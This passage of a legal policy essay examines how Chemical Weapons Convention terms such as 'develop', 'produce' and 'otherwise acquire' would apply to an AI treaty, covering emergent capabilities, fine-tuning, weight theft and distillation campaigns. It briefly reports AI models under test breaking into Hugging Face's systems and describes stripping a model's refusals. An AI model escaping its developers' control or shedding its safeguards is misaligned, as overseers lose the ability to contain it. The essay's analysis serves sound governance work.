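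Part of the reason is arithmetic. Imagine that a working exploit takes twenty steps, that every step has to be right, and that the model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily with the size of the training run:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all twenty |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 12% |
| 95% | about 36% |
| 99% | about 82% |

Testers who gave the weakest of these models fifty attempts would probably see no successes. After a few steady improvements, the model succeeds most of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although nothing inside the model changed suddenly. Scoring each step of a task would give some warning, but only about abilities that someone had thought to score.

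Perplexity is another form of the loss, so the weaknesses that Kaplan and Ivanov describe in perplexity affect these forecasts too. A company could also forecast the result of its pre-training perfectly and still not foresee what reinforcement learning would add.

The drafters of an AI treaty must therefore decide whether "develop" covers only capabilities a developer aimed to create or also those that arise unintentionally. Under the first reading, Model M's developer never developed the prohibited capability, and the ban misses the case that matters most. Under the second, the developer is in breach as soon as the capability appears, perhaps weeks before anyone notices. No government could honestly promise that its companies would avoid such a breach unless it stopped large training runs.

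A duty to test during training, and to stop if the prohibited capability appears, would be more workable than a duty never to produce it unexpectedly, because a company can comply with it. Developers save the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, which testers could examine. If the developer of Model M had to test at 10^25 FLOP and again each time the total doubled, the tests would fall on roughly days 3, 6, 12 and 23 of a 29-day run. The capability could still appear in the last six days. Testers could also miss it earlier, because a checkpoint has not had the later training that makes a model's abilities easy to use. And a checkpoint that fails the test is itself a copy with the prohibited capability.

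### Fine-tuning, tools and tests

The draft superintelligence treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* counts fine-tuning, but not prompting, as training. This rule is easy to apply but gives odd results in some cases. Fine-tuning Model M to write in a bank's house style is a training run, but connecting the model to hacking tools and a list of targets is not.

The CWC would treat the tools differently. A shell designed to spread nerve agent is itself a chemical weapon under Article II, so designing the shell is development, even though it doesn't change the agent. By the same reasoning, someone who builds software to connect Model M to power stations' control systems for an attack has developed part of a weapon without changing the model's weights. The company whose ordinary web browser the model uses in the attack is in the same position as the wind tunnel's owner.

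Fine-tuning is difficult to classify because it can either teach a model something new, given enough data about a subject, or make an existing ability usable. Sometimes a few hundred examples are enough to make a model do a difficult task. So few examples could hardly have taught it the task from nothing, so the model already had the ability. In that case the original developer created the ability and the fine-tuner made it usable, and a law that held only one of them responsible would ignore the other's contribution.

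Testers deliberately bring out abilities that a treaty would prohibit. To learn whether Model M can write exploits, a tester may remove its refusals, give it tools and let it try hundreds of times. Casey-Maslen counts the testing of prototypes as development, and the CWC's list of development facilities includes "test and evaluation sites". If an AI treaty used "develop" in the same sense, the tester would count as a developer, with the absurd result that nobody could lawfully find out which models the ban covered. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, lists testing models for dangerous abilities before release as a possible safeguard.

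The Convention handles the equivalent problem by permitting protective work within limits. A state may keep a single small-scale facility to make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, for example to develop defences against them. An AI treaty could similarly license evaluators, but it could not limit them to a small amount of the prohibited capability. A tester who has removed Model M's refusals has a complete and more dangerous version of the model, and a prompt that brings out the capability may be only a paragraph long.

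### The toxicity experiment of 2022

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published an experiment in which they changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model to favor toxicity. In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000 candidate molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not make any of them.

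This work could count as development under the CWC even though no weapon existed, since people develop things that do not exist yet. That it all happened on a computer is a weak defence. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty does not cover computer simulations because it bans only explosions, but the CWC's ban on development has no such limit. The researchers' purpose is a better defence. They wanted to warn people about misuse, which falls comfortably within the research and protective purposes that the CWC permits. On this reading, a weapons laboratory that ran the same program for the same six hours to choose an agent would have started to develop a chemical weapon, even if its list of molecules was identical.

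A programme to make a new agent would start with a search for promising compounds, so a list of molecules predicted to be deadly could arguably count as development. The predictions may be wrong, and a molecule on the list may be impossible to make or may break down in storage. This uncertainty is a good reason for inspectors not to accuse anyone on the basis of a list, but a weaker reason to read "develop" as excluding the search.

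The OPCW working group, which met during 2025, considers the experiment a dual-use concern. In its view, some models of this kind reduce the expertise people need to explore hazardous chemicals. The need for practical know-how, precursors, equipment and supply chains used to be a serious obstacle to making nerve agents, and the group finds that AI tools for planning syntheses now lower the technical barrier.

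Automated laboratories could weaken the other obstacles. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The group cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations of this kind. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. Someone who combined such services with a design tool could in principle go from an idea to a compound without handling the ingredients. Inspectors who watched only for purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of this activity.

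For this reason the group wants a list of warning signs in digital records, such as unusual queries on synthesis platforms, anonymised access for sensitive work, and rapid work on new precursors. These signs are evidence of purpose, which is needed to apply the Convention. But most of them would be in private companies' logs, and the group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It recommends that the OPCW keep a list of vendors and try to make them aware of the risks. Some of the tools are open-source and can be run on a user's own machine, where no vendor keeps a log.

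The group also recommends that OPCW staff explore similar tools for mapping the chemicals closely related to known agents, and for seeking ways to make those agents from chemicals that the Schedules do not list. These calculations resemble the one from 2022, and their purpose is to find gaps in the verification system before somebody else does. A treaty that banned the calculation itself would also prevent inspectors from doing this work.

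### The draft treaty's presumption

The draft superintelligence treaty cannot rely on purpose to the same extent, because it is also meant to prevent an accident. It forbids states to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The commentary in *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with the protocol on blinding lasers, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people and does not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident.

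The words "seek to" extend the ban to the stage before any training. A company that announced superintelligence as its goal and began hiring for it would arguably already be in breach. States must also avoid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress it would take. This phrase is vague, and the CWC's negotiators faced a similar objection when Sweden proposed banning preparations for chemical warfare as part of a wider concept of "chemical weapons capability". According to Bernauer, critics replied that the obligation was hard to define, almost impossible to verify and likely to hamper legitimate defence. The negotiators eventually banned military preparations anyway.

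The draft covers research more fully than the CWC does. It provides for restricted research, and it defines the methods behind frontier models to include architectures, training algorithms and ways of selecting data. It does this because a better method produces the same ability from a smaller training run, so research alone can undermine a limit on the size of runs. This is close to the British wording of 1969, which governments left out of the biological weapons treaty.

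The draft uses a presumption to establish a project's aim. If a project exceeds the limits on training and the treaty's agency has not authorised it, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This removes the need to find direct evidence of intent. The developer knows far more about its plans than an inspector does, and it can ask for authorisation before it starts. The presumption does not apply to projects below the limits, so it would not normally cover a spellchecker, even though the authors acknowledge that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include one.

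Under a similar rule in the CWC, a plant counts as a weapons plant, whatever its owner says, if it is equipped to make more than a tonne a year of a chemical that could serve as a weapon and that has no permitted use in such amounts. That is fair, because hardly anyone would build such a plant for another reason. A large training run is much weaker evidence of a prohibited aim. Most developers who exceeded the limit would be after a commercial product or a scientific result, but under the draft everyone would still have to assume that they were trying to build something that could kill everybody.

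A drug company that trained a large protein model without permission would fall under this rule, and so might a university that miscounted its FLOP. In an urgent case, the agency's director-general could also lower the limits immediately, and the change could stand for thirty days before it needed the Executive Council's approval. A training run that was lawful when it began might therefore become unlawful. The draft does not provide a way to rebut the presumption, though it does have a process for resolving disputes. The accusation would be a serious one, since the commentary compares a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

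The case for prohibiting unauthorised training runs without requiring proof of the developer's aim depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. If such a run could kill everyone, waiting for that proof would be reckless, and losing some medical research would be a small harm by comparison. For someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or controllable, the rule gives up useful work for very little benefit.

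The drafters could avoid some of the unfairness without deciding that question. They could make unauthorised training above the limits an offence in itself and keep the charge of seeking superintelligence for cases with evidence of it. Inspectors would still stop the same training runs, but the drug company would only have broken a licensing rule, and other governments would not have to treat it as though it had sought superintelligence.

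## Producing models and copies

For a licensing offence of that kind, "produce" seems a better verb than "develop", because whether a plant made a chemical doesn't depend on what its owner intended. Article II defines the production of a chemical as "its formation through chemical reaction". Strictly, this definition serves the rules for inspecting industry, not the ban in Article I, but it is the only definition of production in the Convention. According to the U.S. government, because the definition is in Article II, states can't make reservations to it or change it through the procedure for technical amendments.

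The Convention distinguishes production, which forms a new chemical, from "processing", which covers physical steps, such as purification, that leave the chemical as it was. Filling a shell with nerve agent doesn't form a new chemical, but the Convention counts a building equipped for filling shells as a "chemical weapons production facility", so producing a weapon includes more than making the poison. An AI treaty would face a similar choice, because production could mean training, which creates a model's weights, or copying, which puts the weights on a machine where somebody can use them. These definitions would have very different results.

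### From the flask to the factory

A chemist can make a few grams of a nerve agent in a flask. Making tonnes is harder, partly because it is more difficult to remove the heat that many reactions give off. This heat escapes through the walls of the vessel. A vessel ten times as long, wide and tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. A reaction that was easy to control in the flask can overheat uncontrollably in the larger vessel. Engineers therefore usually build a pilot plant before a full-size one with its own cooling, corrosion-resistant equipment, air filters and waste treatment.

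The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had chemists who could make sarin, and its members killed people with it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But the plant the cult built to make sarin by the tonne leaked and never worked properly.

Other governments have a good chance of noticing a chemical weapons plant, and a state needs one even if it uses someone else's research. The structures of the classic nerve agents have been public for decades, so a state that wants sarin has little left to develop, and a ban on development alone would hardly affect it.

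The Convention defines a production facility as equipment, and the building around it, designed, built or used at any time since 1946 for the last chemical step in making a Schedule 1 chemical or an unlisted chemical that falls under the one-tonne rule. Schedule 1 lists the classic agents and their key precursors. Equipment for filling weapons also counts. A government must declare such a plant even if it was demolished decades ago. The definition excludes plants that can make less than a tonne a year, the single small-scale facility for protective work, and plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product, if this makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output and inspectors can visit.

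By 2018, fourteen states had declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses. Article V of the Chemical Weapons Convention required each state to stop work at these plants at once and to start destroying them, at its own expense, within a year of joining. A state could ask to convert a plant only "in exceptional cases of compelling need", and the members voted on each request. In 2004 they let Libya convert its plant at Rabta to make medicines. A converted plant had to be no easier to turn back to making weapons than any other peaceful plant, and inspectors kept monitoring it.

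### If production means training

Model M's developer probably made some small trial runs, similar to those in a pilot plant, before the month-long run on a hundred thousand chips. The full-size run then produced the finished model, so no later stage corresponded to factory production.

"Develop" and "produce" would therefore nearly always cover the same conduct, but dropping "produce" could still be a mistake. Casey-Maslen defined development as ending where production starts. If a court took that literally and regarded training as production, a treaty that banned only development would cover the planning and trial runs but not the full training run that creates the model.

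"Produce" also covers imitators. Suppose a rival company repeats Model M's training run from a published description of its architecture, data and settings. The rival could hardly be said to have developed anything, but it has used another 10^26 FLOP to produce a second model with the prohibited capability. A state that makes sarin from an old formula likewise produces a weapon without developing one.

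Under this reading, fine-tuning is also production, and it requires no facility comparable to a chemical plant. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples of a thousand tokens each would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Model M originally. Sixteen H100s could do this in about a quarter of an hour. If the fine-tuning removed the model's refusals, it would produce a more dangerous model, and inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss it.

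Large training runs are easier to detect, but the prohibited capability may arise by accident, as it did with Model M. The CWC's exception for by-products covers a similar situation in chemistry. However, a chemist can measure, separate and destroy a by-product, while nobody can measure how much of Model M consists of the ability to write exploits. The exception's condition about inspection is more useful. A treaty could excuse a capability that appeared by accident if the developer had registered the run, tested the model on schedule and reported what it found.

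### If production means copying

The developer's storage system probably keeps several copies of Model M in different buildings, in case a disk fails. To serve customers, the developer also loads the model into the memory of, say, a thousand clusters of sixteen chips. If each cluster restarts once a week, this adds up to more than 4,000 acts of production a month, none of which gives anyone a new capability. A bank that backs up its licensed copy every night would add another thirty. It isn't clear that each restart makes a copy in the ordinary sense, because each chip holds only part of the weights.

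Production capacity is also an odd measure when applied to AI models. In the CWC, it means how much of a specific chemical a plant could make in a year, based on test runs or, if there are none, on the plant's design. The data centre in the example could train about twelve models of Model M's size in a year. In the same time, a person with a one-gigabit-per-second connection and enough drives could make about 3,900 copies. If copies count as production, that person would have over three hundred times the data centre's capacity.

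Courts and legislatures have already had trouble with verbs like "produce". In 1993 a US appeals court held that loading a program into a computer's working memory makes a copy of it under copyright law. Five years later, Congress had to exempt copies made by switching on a computer to repair it. The European Union's copyright directive of 2001 exempts temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process.

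English criminal law is a closer comparison because it forbids "making" a certain kind of file, an indecent image of a child. Around 2000 the courts held that downloading such an image counts as making it, because downloading creates a new copy on the computer. The sentencing guidelines later separated the two acts again, treating simple downloading as possession and only the creation of the original image as production.

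The drafters of an AI treaty could define production from the start as any training that creates, adds or restores a prohibited capability, and leave accumulated copies to the ban on stockpiling. This would leave few gaps, because whoever makes a copy must then keep it, pass it on or delete it.

### Destroying or converting a data centre

If an AI treaty also copied the CWC's rule on production facilities, the rule would cover the data centre that trained Model M, because a single use is enough. The definition of a production facility does not contain the word "primarily", which exempts the wind tunnel from the rule on development sites. The definition covers only the part of a site that houses the final stage of production, but this limit would not help the data centre, because the same chips train the prohibited model and the permitted ones.

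A hundred thousand H100s would cost about $3 billion at the price that the draft superintelligence treaty's commentary gives for sixteen. Destroying them would cut off the bank, the hospital and every other customer, and Model M would survive if one drive holding a copy had left the building. It would also prevent the next large training run there, but destroying any other data centre of the same size would have the same benefit. A nerve agent plant is dangerous because of what somebody built it to do, but this data centre is no more dangerous than a similar one that has never trained anything prohibited.

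The CWC's test for conversion would accomplish nothing here, although conversion sounds more sensible. Once Model M's training run ends, the data centre is no easier to use for prohibited training than any other data centre, so it would pass the test without any changes.

A more demanding conversion would delete the weights, checkpoints and training data, and then make large training runs impractical. During training, many thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly over a very fast network. When the chips only run a finished model, each group of sixteen can work separately. Engineers could therefore remove the fast links between groups, and the centre could still serve its customers. But the owner could put the cables back, and researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, so inspectors would have to stay, as they did at the converted chemical plants. A government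 willing to accept that for one data centre would have little reason to exempt the others, and the treaty would end up limiting chip clusters in general, regardless of what they had produced.

### Autonomous weapons and their hardware

"Produce" keeps more of its meaning when the software needs a particular machine. In September 2026, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report that characterises such a system as weapons and technological components "operating together", able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. An army with a thousand autonomous drones has a thousand airframes, which an inspector could count. Copying the targeting software would not give the army any more drones.

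The count has limits. An army might make 10,000 remotely piloted drones autonomous with one software update, without adding any airframes. Under the group's wording, this would plausibly create 10,000 new autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record shortly before the report was adopted that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for.

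Networks make counting harder still. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a part belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third unit may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. It may not be possible to determine in advance which parts make up the system. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed, but Sari's reading seems more natural. An inspector could still count the launchers in such a network, but perhaps not the autonomous weapons.

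The expert group came close to adopting a list of verbs like the CWC's. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft from December of that year, says that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that they cannot use in compliance with the laws of war. They could retain such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, and only in the minimum quantity necessary. The list omits "develop", and another paragraph requires states only to take the prohibitions into account during design and development. A state could therefore write and test the software for a forbidden weapon, which may be most of the work, before the ban on manufacturing applied.

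The draft superintelligence treaty's central promise does the opposite and includes "develop" but not "produce". Both choices make some sense, because a factory still has to build an autonomous drone after its designers have finished, while Model M needs no factory.

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing from the draft on 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September meeting, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers.

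Before the report was adopted, Türkiye also stated for the record that nothing in it should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require states to share source code or training data. Under a reservation like that, inspectors would have to rely mostly on the factory for verification, and they would have very little to examine for a model such as M, which has no factory.

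In November the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the group's work. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol, but had not set out any specific prohibitions (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The conference's 128 member states instead agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, after some objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether the instrument will be legally binding (CNA, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Governments that want a ban on manufacturing these weapons will have to argue for it again.

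## Acquiring weights by theft, download or imitation

A state can also obtain a weapon that someone else developed and produced. Article I covers this with "otherwise acquire", a catch-all that includes purchase, gift, capture, theft and any route the drafters did not foresee. The U.S. government reads it as a ban on "obtaining chemical weapons through any means".

States have acquired chemical weapons by several of these routes. In 1945 the Allies captured German bombs filled with tabun, and Britain shipped tens of thousands of them home. Albania declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, that a foreign supplier, probably China, had provided in the 1970s.

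The word "otherwise" in the Convention's phrase "otherwise acquire" implies that developing and producing are themselves ways of acquiring, so an accuser doesn't have to show which route a state took. Hong Kong's bill to implement the Convention has much the same effect. According to a Hong Kong Legislative Council brief, the bill's central clause prohibits possession and does not mention acquisition. The clause still covers someone who buys a shell, because the buyer then possesses it.

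The route matters more for an AI model, because it affects what the acquirer gets. Somebody who wants Model M without training it from scratch can download the weights if the developer has published them, or steal them if it hasn't. They can also train another model to imitate Model M's answers, which produces a different model, so it is debatable whether this counts as acquiring Model M.

### Downloading open weights

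If Model M's developer published the file, anyone with a terabyte of storage could have all of it the same day, including the prohibited capability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to protect closed models, describes a closed model as one that outsiders cannot "obtain, modify, or host" without the owner's permission. Anyone who downloaded Model M could do all three, and the developer couldn't later monitor how they used it or switch it off.

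Downloading the weights is free, but running the model takes sixteen H100s, which rent for $32 an hour, assuming $2 per chip per hour.

The server that supplies the file logs each download, perhaps with an internet address and an account name. A weapons programme's download would look like any other in the log, because everyone downloads the same terabyte. The Iranian order for medetomidine drew attention because it was far too large for the department that placed it, whereas a weapons programme needs no more of Model M than a hospital does. The programme could also avoid the original server, since other people would soon be offering copies. If it got the file from somebody's portable drive, there would be no download log.

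Testers found Model M's prohibited capability only after training, and they could just as easily have found it a month after publication. In that case, everyone who downloaded the model during that month would have acquired a prohibited system without any way of knowing it. A fair statute would punish only those who knew what they were acquiring. The prohibition on retaining covers whether the others may keep their copies, and the prohibition on transfer covers the publisher's responsibility.

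### Stealing closed weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the same file that anyone could have downloaded if the developer had released it. The thief may lack the developer's software for running the model efficiently and won't receive later versions, but neither is a serious obstacle for a state with competent engineers.

Stealing a model's weights saves a lot of money. Model M's training run used about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at two dollars an hour, not counting salaries or failed experiments. The thief mainly gains time, though, because the cost of training an equal model from scratch keeps falling.

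Moving the file is quick. A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

Stolen chemicals leave a gap in an inventory. If a thief takes 200 kilograms from a depot that holds ten tonnes of nerve agent, an inspector who adds up what has come in and subtracts what has gone out will expect to find 10,000 kilograms but will weigh only 9,800. If the scales are accurate only to half a per cent, a loss of 50 kilograms, enough for five million doses of ten milligrams, could pass as measurement error. More accurate scales would reveal smaller thefts, because whatever the thief takes is missing from the depot.

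Better measurement doesn't help detect the theft of Model M, because the theft leaves the original in place. The developer would count the same number of its own copies before and after any number of thefts. A checksum, a short number computed from every byte of the file, would only confirm that nobody had altered it.

The Convention's legal terms assume that taking an object from someone leaves them without it. The Convention covers weapons that a state "owns or possesses", and the U.S. government explains that ownership is a legal relationship to an object and possession a physical one. If someone steals a drum of nerve agent, the depot still owns it but no longer possesses it. A thief who steals Model M by copying its weights gains possession, but the developer still possesses the model too.

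The developer therefore has to monitor the data leaving its servers. A thousand-token answer is about five kilobytes of text, so a terabyte of outgoing data equals 200 million answers and ought to stand out. Limiting the speed of the outgoing connection also helps. At ten megabits per second, the servers could still send 250 such answers every second, but stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced limits of this kind in May 2025.

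A cap doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive. The developer can log every read of the file, but in the earlier example its own clusters load the model more than 4,000 times a month, so the thief's copy may look like another routine load.

### Security levels and known leaks

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on how to protect weights. It defined five levels of security, identified 38 distinct ways to attack, and estimated how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

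These levels show which thieves a developer can keep out. The highest level matters most for a treaty, because the parties are states and some of them run the most capable hacking operations in the world. A company whose defences stop criminals may still have little protection against a government that has promised not to acquire the model and intends to break its promise.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and lists 44 ways to attack them. These insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights, though it thinks most leading developers may already take the measures that the lower levels require. Somebody who steals a method must still do the training, so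 under a CWC-style ban the theft looks more like a step in development than acquisition of a prohibited system.

The attackers may also have changed since 2024. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share models.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider stealing a leading company's closed weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a careful thief would copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so the company might not notice. A company that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government might also keep quiet to learn more about the thief.

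Some weights have leaked through people who had permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of one of the French developer's models. The leaked file carried a watermark, which can help a company recognise its model but doesn't enable it to recover the copies.

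A case at Google shows how slowly a victim may notice theft. In 2022, Linwei Ding, an engineer there, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. He had taken more than 500 by the time Google discovered this in late 2023. The files were not weights, but weights can also be copied without removing the originals.

Inspectors who can examine a suspected stolen model's weights have a good test, which is to compare them with the original's. An exact match is conclusive, and even a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. The comparison requires access to the suspect's computers, so it is more useful for confirming a suspected theft than for discovering one.

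### Imitating a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. An outsider can do it without access to the teacher's weights by sending the teacher many prompts, storing the answers, and training the student to produce similar ones.

An outsider usually gets less information from the teacher than its owner does. For each word of an answer, a model computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks one. An owner can train the student on these probabilities, so the student learns, for instance, that the teacher gave one word 60 per cent and another 30. An outsider typically sees only the word the teacher picked and has to collect more answers to learn the same thing. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are therefore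 valuable, because each contains much more of the method.

The fullest company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

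In June 2026 Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that the campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a campaign achieved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under one per cent of the February total, but in some of them Claude graded answers against a set of criteria. A student model can learn from these grades by trial and error, and even a short grade can influence a long stretch of training. Fine-tuning can work with a few hundred examples, so 150,000 exchanges could have a considerable effect.

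By a rough calculation, this can be cheap. If the 16 million answers averaged a thousand tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens and cost $240,000 at $15 per million tokens, a typical list price for answers from a strong model. Training a student with a trillion parameters on all of them would take about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Model M's training run, and cost around $135,000 in rented chips. The actual costs were probably higher, because programming tasks often involve much longer exchanges, although resellers also offered access at well below the official price.

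The calculation leaves out the most expensive part, the student model. Those 16 billion tokens are a thousandth of what Model M's developer used, far too few to train a large model from scratch. The student must already be competent before it can learn much from the teacher's answers. A distiller can train such a model at great expense or start from someone else's open weights.

Distillation leaves far more evidence than a download or a well-executed theft, because the teacher's owner handles every request. Anthropic found accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Many of the prompts were ordinary requests, such as for careful data analysis, and became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Resellers made the pattern harder to see by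 mixing this traffic with other customers' requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

A student model trained to imitate a teacher model carries less evidence of its origin than a stolen copy does. Its weights need not resemble the teacher's, so comparing the two models' weights, which can expose a stolen copy, doesn't work. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT when users asked what it was. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or the web pages in its training data may have contained many of them.

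In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, which named six Chinese companies, the four above plus StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also called DeepSeek's stated $5.6 million cost of training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

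The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the companies responded to requests for comment. Almost all the public evidence comes from the companies that say they were victims, which compete with the accused, and from those companies' own government. The evidence that large campaigns took place looks strong, since it includes specific accounts and dates. It is much less clear how much the campaigns contributed to the student models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any one company's models.

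### Whether distillation is acquisition

If a student model ends up with the prohibited capability, its maker has breached a CWC-style ban, whichever of the ban's verbs applies. The choice of verb still affects when the breach begins, what counts as evidence and whether the teacher model's owner can make the conduct lawful by consenting to it.

Distillation is arguably a form of acquisition, because the distiller gets an ability from somebody who already had it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, much as a buyer switches to a better product. The US bill against model theft refers to "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities", and an earlier Just Security article describes a student model as "acquiring capabilities" more cheaply than by training from scratch.

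Models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to a White House memorandum of April 2026 quoted by Asia Times. But part of a capability may be enough. In the earlier example of a twenty-step exploit, a student model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes only about 36 per cent of its attempts, but has a 74 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A treaty could cover a weaker copy, just as diluted nerve agent is still a chemical weapon.

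The argument for calling distillation development is that the distiller needs a capable model of its own, chips to train it on and engineers who know which questions to ask. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the American agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of the companies' "AI development strategy". The US bill refers to acquisition, but it defines an attack by its purpose, which is to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model.

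It is also unclear which model a distiller has acquired. The advisory accused DeepSeek of drawing on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, but a model trained on the outputs of four others is not a copy of any of them. Distillation transfers only text. The CWC's negotiators declined to make states declare transfers of weapon designs, and a state that studies another's designs and builds its own weapon has developed and produced one. If text from a prohibited model counted as part of the model, anyone who trained on web pages would risk violating the prohibition, because many pages now contain AI output.

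The term "acquisition" could mislead treaty drafters into making the prohibition depend on the owner's consent. The US bill excludes training that the teacher model's owner has authorised, which makes sense for a law that protects owners. A disarmament treaty has a different aim. The CWC forbids a state to buy nerve agent from a willing seller, just as it forbids stealing it, and a student model with a prohibited capability is equally dangerous whether or not its maker paid for the teacher's answers. If Model M's own developer distilled it into a version small enough to run on one chip, nothing would have been taken from anyone, yet that version might be the most worrying.

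Imitation is therefore better classed as development, and also as production if a treaty defines production as training. Inspectors would not have to prove where the training data came from or whether anyone objected. Development also begins earlier than acquisition. Someone who collects a model's answers in order to build a prohibited capability has started to develop it, even if the student model turns out too weak to be prohibited, whereas someone who tries to acquire the capability and fails has nothing that the treaty bans. "Otherwise acquire" could then keep its ordinary meaning for weights, which a person either has or doesn't have.

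American law has not settled how to treat unauthorised distillation at scale. Export controls did not cover it in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026). In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its trade blacklist for such distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the model theft bill in April, but *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging its passage in mid-November.

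The bill would let officials infer a distiller's purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of its queries, and from how closely they track the development of another model. An international inspectorate could use the same evidence, but the teacher model's owner holds most of it. To accuse a Chinese company, inspectors would have to ask an American one for its customers' records, and the Chinese government could fairly ask to see those records. The student model's training data would be better evidence because it should contain the teacher's answers, but it is stored on the distiller's servers, and the distiller can delete it once training ends.

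Deleting the data would not affect the student model, and its maker could still publish its weights like those of any other model. Just Security cites an analysis which found that Chinese developers are using a few companies' open-weight releases to adopt capabilities those companies extracted. These developers have downloaded a file and may never have prompted Claude, so sanctions against the original distillers would not easily reach them.

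## Stockpiling when one copy is enough

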